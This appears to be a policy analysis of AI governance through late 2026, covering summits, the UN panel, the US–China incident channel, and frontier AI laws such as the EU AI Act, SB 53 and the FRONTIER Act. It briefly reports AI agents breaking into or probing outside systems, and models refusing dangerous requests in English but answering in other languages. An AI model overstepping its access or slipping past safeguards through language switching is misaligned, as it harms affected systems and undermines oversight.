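The delay is not unusual so far. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took two years and seven months to enter into force, and Convention 108 on data protection took four years and eight months. By early December 2026, the AI convention had been open for signature for two years and three months.

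### The network of AI institutes

At Seoul, governments also agreed to connect the new public institutes that test advanced models. Britain and the United States had announced the first two during the Bletchley summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

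The members run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. An institute that tests only in English would miss this. Members have no duty to share results, and the network cannot approve or block a model.

Several bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The network, which does not include China, survived the change of American government, but as a technical forum for measurement.

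### Paris, 2025

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It dealt mainly with access to the technology, energy use, jobs and trust, and covered catastrophic risk much less than the Bletchley Declaration did.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain seems to have found the text too weak on security, while the United States was wary of international rules in general, so the two refusals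 are poor evidence of a common position.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 governments at the UN agreed to create two bodies on AI, and the General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year summarising the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, with companies and civil society taking part.

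In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the secretary-general's list of panel members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Assembly planned the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel was to present its report at each.

By late 2026, the two bodies could therefore have produced at most one annual report from the panel and one summary of the Geneva discussion by the Dialogue's chairs, neither of which could bind a government. The UN Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 could at least propose a system of control, but the panel may not recommend policies. Its role is closer to that of Bengio's report, except that all UN members had a say in creating the panel.

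### New Delhi, 2026

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration had the support of 88 countries and international organisations at its release, and this time the United States and Britain joined China in endorsing it. The declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access to computing power, training for workers, and uses in science and public services. It leaves security mostly to voluntary measures and industry.

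Some developers also voluntarily committed at the summit to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments were much weaker than those made in Seoul because they contained no promise to hold a model back.

The United States signed the New Delhi text, although Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the country rejected global governance of AI. More governments signed it than the Bletchley text, but they agreed to less on safety.

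### How the United States and China restarted their talks

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold official talks on AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco. Officials held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their published accounts of the meeting.

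Donald Trump and Xi next agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators now did most of the coordinating, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. However, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents on 20 September, the United States kept its controls on advanced chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

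Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed both, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

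The White House claimed that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's account kept "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

### What the incident channel would do

Neither the United States nor China has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, it is unclear from the published texts whether Washington would have to report it, how quickly, or whether China could ask for the company's records.

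Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that hotline in 1963 through a signed memorandum that specified the cable's route. No comparable text on the AI channel had appeared by early December 2026.

Bessent had said the talks might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments have reason to fear these dangers, whichever of them leads in AI.

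The US and China disagree about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese spokesman called it an important pathway and wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

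In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in the city, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, in Chinese, reports that he made no commitment to limit AI development.

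Sharing methods is a modest step. Each country could explain how it checks whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would not have to let the other test its models or promise to stop a release. Sharing could still be useful because China is outside the network of institutes and the two governments have few other official ways to compare methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions.

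The claim that the leaders agreed on these comes from Bessent, who had travelled to Asia with Trump. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both rely on that interview, so neither independently confirms the claim. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

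Bessent's two phrases also set different limits. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a human would be too slow. These guns might break a rule that people must be involved in *any* military decision, but they would probably be allowed under a rule that covers only *major* actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how they would draw this line or monitor compliance.

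The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, and the public evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent was in a good position to know what the leaders discussed, so they probably talked about it, but it is uncertain whether Xi considered it an agreement.

It is also unclear whether the November round promised for the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had interpreted the announcement as probably referring to the Trump–Xi meeting itself. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

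### Sorting the steps

| Step | Date | Who agreed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | 22 May 2019 | 42 countries | Standard |
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | 14 countries and the EU | Institution without rule-making power |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 23 November 2021 | 193 states | Standard |
| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | G7 | Standard, addressed to companies |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
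| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Company pledge |
| Council of Europe convention | 5 September 2024 | 9 countries and the EU on the first day | Treaty signed |
| Network of AI institutes | November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Borderline institution |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies | Declaration |
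| UN panel | 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Institution, advisory only |
| UN Global Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Borderline institution |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and bodies | Declaration |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | United States and China | Declaration |
| Understanding on military decisions | 19 November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Oral report, no published text |

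The Hiroshima code is closer to a standard than to a declaration because it lists specific actions for developers to take. It is an awkward fit, though, because the G7 has no permanent staff and wrote the code for companies rather than for other countries to adopt.

The network has members and a coordinator but depends on the staff of national institutes, and the Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting. The UN panel is more clearly an institution, though its members are individual experts, not states. The first international institution on AI dates from June 2020 or as late as August 2025, depending on which of these bodies count. None of them can inspect companies the way the IAEA can inspect nuclear plants, or write technical rules for its members the way ICAO does.

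## National AI laws, and whether they came after the summits

When governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, none of them had a statute aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted the first such law in June 2024, and South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. China had regulated AI services for the public a few months before the summit. President Biden issued an executive order two days before the summit, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. So the declarations came before the laws on the most capable models, but the only treaty on AI was still not in force in December 2026, after all these laws had passed.

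A **frontier AI law** is a binding rule for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers mostly identify these models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while dangerous abilities may show up only in later tests.

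### China's rules for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* on 10 July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They do not apply to companies that only develop a model or use it internally.

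Providers must use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and stop illegal output when they find it, retraining the model if necessary. Their services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

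These duties apply to a small company's chatbot as much as to the country's best model, so the Measures are not a frontier AI law. China already had AI rules on algorithms that recommend content, which took effect in March 2022, and on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and the policy database AGORA, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying mainly to the government. But it also placed requirements on companies, by telling the Department of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected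 the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

The administration announced in January 2024 that it had begun to require these reports. That September the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make them regular, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to PPC Land.

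The order is a doubtful case of a binding national rule because it was addressed to officials, and only a few companies ever had to report under it. Still, those companies had a legal duty to report, so the order was closer to a regulation than the 1992 contract for internet names was.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and regulated others according to their risk. It set no duties for general-purpose models, but the member governments and the European Parliament added some in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT brought such models to a wide public. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

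The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every developer selling such a model in the EU must document it for regulators, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training material, as Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* explains. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

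A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they comply. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now fine a developer up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### South Korea and Japan

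South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit, and took effect a year later. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices. The Act's implementing decree also requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce the risks of those models. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

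Japan's AI bill became law on 4 June 2025. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, and it lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies. Companies have a duty to cooperate but face no fines under the law, which is so light that it barely counts as a binding rule on developers.

### The American state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties.

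SB 53 requires covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who disclose such dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the publishing and reporting rules.

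SB 53 makes the safety framework compulsory, and a company that ignores its own can now face a penalty. But unlike the companies' pledge in Seoul, the law contains no general duty to withhold a model.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The New York law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Tam writes that developers there will need an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028. New York and California rely mainly on what companies publish and report. Connecticut's rules are narrower, covering internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

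California also began to prepare for outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

State AI laws are not national rules, just as Connecticut's aviation law of 1911 and Hesse's data protection law of 1970 were not. In practice, the AI laws still apply to the leading developers, which sell their models in every state.

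### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. For most of Trump's second term, the federal argument was about whether states should have their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the laws in California and New York remained in place.

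On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The order restored less than Trump had revoked, because Biden had required companies to report.

On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into or probed outside systems, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The accord is voluntary, and the executive order Trump signed that day changed the government's preferred term for AI to "Super Intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive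 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to hire its own external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The published deadlines came with no penalties.

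#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows it going to two House committees that day. It would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how duties would increase with a company's size:

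- Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.
- A *large* developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to its records and risk assessments.

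If the outside organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per day.

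None of the state laws described above gives officials a comparable power to stop a model. But the July version of the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

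On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

#### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January 2027. Several other AI bills are waiting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists one that would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, and another that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it.

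The National Law Review expects hearings early in 2027 but warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. To override a veto from Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety rules, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House.

If Congress passed a frontier AI law in its first month, the law would come more than three years after the Bletchley summit. For now, the United States is in roughly the same position on AI as it was on aviation in the early 1920s, when some states had laws, the country had signed an international text, and Congress had not acted.

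### The lags

The table compares the timing of each law with that of the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The last column uses 1 February 2027, the earliest date the convention could take effect.

| National or state rule | Became law | Lag to Bletchley (1 November 2023) | Lag to treaty signature (5 September 2024) | Lag to treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
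| China, generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | +3½ months | +1 year 2 months | At least +3 years 6½ months |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | +2 days | +10 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU, AI Act | 13 June 2024 | −7½ months | +12 weeks | At least +2 years 7½ months |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | −1 year 2½ months | −4½ months | At least +2 years |
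| Japan, AI law | 4 June 2025 | −1 year 7 months | −9 months | At least +1 year 8 months |
| California, SB 53 (state) | 29 September 2025 | −1 year 11 months | −1 year 1 month | At least +1 year 4 months |
| New York, RAISE Act (state) | December 2025 | About −2 years 1½ months | About −1 year 3½ months | At least +1 year 1 month |
| Illinois, SB 315 (state) | Mid-2026 | About −2½ years | About −2 years | At least +6 months |

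The laws come later still if they are dated from the day their duties began. China's would come eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit instead of sixteen. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began 21 months after the summit, and California's 26 months after it. The American order would move from before the summit to after it, because the administration did not start requiring reports until about three months after Biden signed it.

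The Bletchley declaration came before the laws on frontier AI. Atomic energy followed the same order. The United States signed a declaration on the subject in 1945 and passed its Atomic Energy Act eight and a half months later, in 1946, a gap close to the one between Bletchley and the AI Act. This order proves little about governments' priorities, since they can agree on a declaration in weeks, while the AI Act took more than three years.

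For AI in general, whether national or international rules came first depends on which rules are counted. The OECD's Recommendation of May 2019 came before China's first rules on algorithms and more than four years before its generative AI measures. But the EU's GDPR, adopted in 2016, had already restricted important decisions made entirely by computer. Peru published a law promoting AI on 5 July 2023, five days before China issued its generative AI measures, though Peru's law put few duties on developers.

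Most of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley had no frontier AI law of their own before the summit, and many still had none years later. Britain, the host, promised rules for developers of the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not published a bill a year later. The typical country signed the international declaration first and may never pass a national law. Most of the signatories that do have a law are EU members, whose law came from the EU.

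Whether these laws came before international institutions depends on which institution counts as the first. They all came after the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded in June 2020 but could not make rules. If the first real institution is the UN's scientific panel of August 2025, the AI Act came 14 months before it and the South Korean law seven months before.

### The treaty

The EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even if four more had ratified before the end of that month,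 the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until 1 February 2027.

The usual claim that national rules come first is therefore right about AI if only treaties in force count, but the results are mixed if a signed treaty is enough. The EU's twelve-week lead deserves little weight, because the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention were negotiated at the same time. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention four days before the EU's governments gave the AI Act final approval.

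EU officials saw the treaty as an extension of their own law. When the EU signed it, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global," according to Eunews. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, and European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the treaty as taking existing EU policies into an international framework. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so European companies got few if any new duties. But von der Leyen had an obvious reason to claim credit for the EU, and the United States, Canada and Japan also helped write the treaty.

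Ratification may be slow because it usually needs a parliament's approval and sometimes new laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference of members, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how they carry it out. It discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the convention as "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Under the general law of treaties, a government that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but this is a weak constraint on a government writing a frontier AI law.

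### What the drafters borrowed

The clearest link between a summit text and a national law is in the EU's AI Act. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also mentions a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", wording that matches the G7's Hiroshima code.

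Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, weeks after both texts came out, so the drafters almost certainly copied them. But the EU had helped write both, and its officials may have supplied some of the wording. A recital creates no duties of its own. The European Parliament had already voted in June 2023 to make developers of these models assess and reduce their risks. The international texts influenced which dangers the Act treats as systemic, but the EU would have regulated the models without them.

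The connection between national AI laws and the summits is looser in Asia. Japan had led the Hiroshima Process, and its law requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, but members of its parliament had been working on AI bills for years before that. China issued its measures before the Bletchley summit, so the drafters could not have used the summit's declaration. The measures do include a clause encouraging Chinese participation in making international rules on generative AI.

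California's SB 53 is linked to the summits through the AI companies. When legislators passed it, they noted that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The Seoul commitments had pushed more companies to publish frameworks, which made it easier to require them by law. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before Seoul, so the idea did not come from the summit. SB 53 also makes large developers explain how they take account of international standards. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar clause on "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". A summit text could affect American companies through such clauses without Congress voting on it.

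Biden's order built on voluntary commitments that his administration had obtained from 15 American companies in 2023, according to the White House (2024). American officials promoted similar ideas in the Hiroshima talks, so the national and international texts resemble each other partly because the same people worked on both.

Later drafters also took their measure of a frontier model from the order. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act repeat its threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" word for word, and South Korea's decree uses the same number. None of the summit declarations set a threshold.

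## Why the order differs from case to case

For each main international step, the table gives the lag in years for the first country known to have had a binding rule, the technology leader and a typical country. A positive figure means the national rule came first. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the lag to signing or adoption and the second is the lag to entry into force.

| Case and international step | First country | Technology leader | Typical country |
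|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, UN commission (1946) | New Zealand, +0.1 | United States, −0.5 | Probably negative |
| Atomic energy, IAEA Statute (1956 / 1957) | New Zealand, +10.9 / +11.6 | United States, +10.2 / +11.0 | Probably negative |
| Aviation, Paris Convention (1919 / 1922) | Britain, +8.4 / +11.1 | Germany, about +5 / +8 or more | Australia, −1.1 / +1.6 |
| Aviation, Chicago Convention (1944 / 1947) | Britain, +33.5 / +35.8 | United States, +18.6 / +20.9 | Australia, +24.0 / +26.3 |
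| Recombinant DNA in laboratories, European recommendation (1982) | United States, +6.0 | United States, +6.0 | No rule yet, so negative |
| Biological weapons, Convention (1972 / 1975) | Britain, −1.8 / +1.1 | United States, −18.1 / −15.2 | Unknown |
| Modified organisms, Cartagena Protocol (2000 / 2003) | Denmark, +13.7 / +17.3 | United States, +13.6 / +17.2 | Kenya, about −9 / −5.5 |
| Internet names, ICANN (1998) | No clear binding rule | United States, +5.9 if the 1992 agreement counts | Probably negative |
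| Digital copyright, WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996 / 2002) | United States, −1.9 / +3.4 | United States, −1.9 / +3.4 | Canada, −15.5 / −10.3 |
| Data protection, Convention 108 (1981 / 1985) | Sweden, +7.7 / +12.4 | United States, no general law | Spain, −11.8 / −7.1 |
| Cybercrime, Budapest Convention (2001 / 2004) | Sweden, +28.5 / +31.1 | United States, +17.1 / +19.7 | Philippines, +1.4 / +4.0 |
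| Frontier AI, Bletchley Declaration (2023) | EU, −0.6 | United States, no federal law | No law yet |
| Frontier AI, Council of Europe convention (2024 / not in force) | EU, +0.2 / at least +2.6 | United States, no federal law | No law yet |

At least one country had a national rule before each of the eight treaties in the table that entered into force. This is weak evidence of a link, because with so many governments able to act, the earliest law will usually come before any given treaty even if the two are unrelated. The typical countries are biased the other way, because countries that are not pioneers tend to act late. Each is also a single example, listed because its dates are known.

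The technology leaders are therefore the better test. Their lags range from minus 18 years for biological weapons to nearly 21 years for aviation, and a good explanation should account for that range.

### Activity that crosses borders

Governments may need an agreement early if people use a technology across borders from the start. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI's harms cross borders, and a country with looser rules might gain an advantage and tempt others to loosen theirs. Multinational companies also develop AI in several countries at once.

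Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, which lists 154 from national authorities and 166 from international organisations, with the organisations overtaking the national authorities in 2020. This is weak evidence about the order of binding rules, because the inventory includes both laws and non-binding texts. Tallberg and colleagues also treat the EU's AI Act as an international initiative, while the table counts EU laws as national rules.

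Early aviation fits the explanation because German balloons landed in France, and governments met to draft a treaty in 1910, before Britain or France had passed an air navigation law. Laboratory work on recombinant DNA also fits, since each experiment mostly stayed inside one building and no treaty followed.

Cybercrime does not fit this explanation, because hackers could reach computers in other countries by the 1980s, yet the American law came 17 years before the Budapest Convention. The Cartagena Protocol also seems not to fit, but that case is less clear. Farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale only in 1996, so governments adopted the Protocol about four years after the trade became important.

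The order seems to depend more on whether a government can protect its own people by acting alone than on whether the activity crosses borders. Congress could punish Americans who broke into American computers regardless of what other countries did, and Britain could close its airspace in 1911 without anyone's consent. But a country that gives up biological weapons on its own is not protected from those of other countries.

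Internet names are an exception even to this version. Everyone needed the same list from the start, so no country could have run a useful system by itself. But an American contractor was already keeping the list, and other countries could join without a treaty.

### Powerful states and their existing rules

Powerful governments might also press other countries to adopt the rules they already have at home, in which case the leader's lag would be positive. The political scientist Drezner gives a theory of this kind in *All Politics Is Global*. He argues that the United States and the EU do the most to shape global regulation because their markets are so large. Foreign companies have to meet their standards to sell there, so other governments have a reason to adopt the same ones.

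In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner adds that trade makes common rules more valuable to both powers, but the cost of changing domestic law stays much the same. That cost is highest in industries that people cannot easily leave, such as farming, because people in them lobby harder to keep existing rules. If the cost is too high, each power keeps its own rules and promotes them abroad. A review from the Carnegie Council quotes his conclusion that agreement among the great powers is "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance".

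Genetically modified organisms fit this theory well. The Cartagena Protocol's procedure for seed resembles the European one, and the United States stayed out of the protocol. Drezner describes the result as an uneasy stalemate, with the rest of the world divided between American and European rules.

He also counts the internet as a success for the theory. He argues that the United States and the EU gained from coordinating domain names and gave up little to do so, and that they created ICANN because weaker states could block action in the ITU. This account overstates European involvement. The American government chose a private corporation over the Geneva plan, and by 2005 the EU wanted governments to have a larger role.

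The Internet Governance Project (2007) objected that ICANN was a deliberate break with both national and intergovernmental rule, because people could influence it without going through a state. This objection was only partly true while the US Commerce Department oversaw the root zone file, but has been stronger since that oversight ended in 2016.

Powerful states do not always export rules they already have. In 1996 the United States pressed for an international ban on devices that break digital locks before Congress had passed one. It also had no federal aviation law when it helped to write the Paris Convention. Convention 108 on data protection drew on the laws of European countries, while the United States had no general data protection law.

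Drezner could fairly reply that his theory is about which agreements work, and that he never claimed to predict their dates. Market size therefore mostly helps to explain who gets their way once negotiations start, and is much less useful for explaining when they start.

### Countries that built regulators early

A large market may be of little use in negotiations if nobody regulates it. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) accepts that market power matters but argues earlier research had neglected domestic institutions. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) tests the role of these institutions by comparing medicines with cosmetics. The United States and Europe are leading markets for both, so market size alone cannot easily explain why the United States led on one and Europe on the other.

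American regulation of medicines began in 1906, and the FDA received its authority over the industry in 1938. Foreign companies needed its approval to sell medicines in the United States, and its inspectors visited their factories. The FDA was the world's reference point until the 1990s. Regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan then began to write common testing guidelines, and nearly sixty had reached the implementation stage by 2003.

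The United States left most cosmetics to an industry-run scheme, while the EU kept binding lists of permitted and prohibited ingredients. The ten Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN copied the European rules in 2003. In 2007, China banned many substances on the EU's prohibited list. Many American companies found it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make different products for different markets.

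Bach and Newman conclude that *regulatory capacity*, a government's ability to write rules, put them into effect and check that companies follow them, shapes who influences international rules. This capacity depends on expert staff, the power to punish and how much one agency is in charge. If only one large market has it, that market's government tends to apply its own rules to foreign companies. Regulators can cooperate closely only if all the main markets have it.

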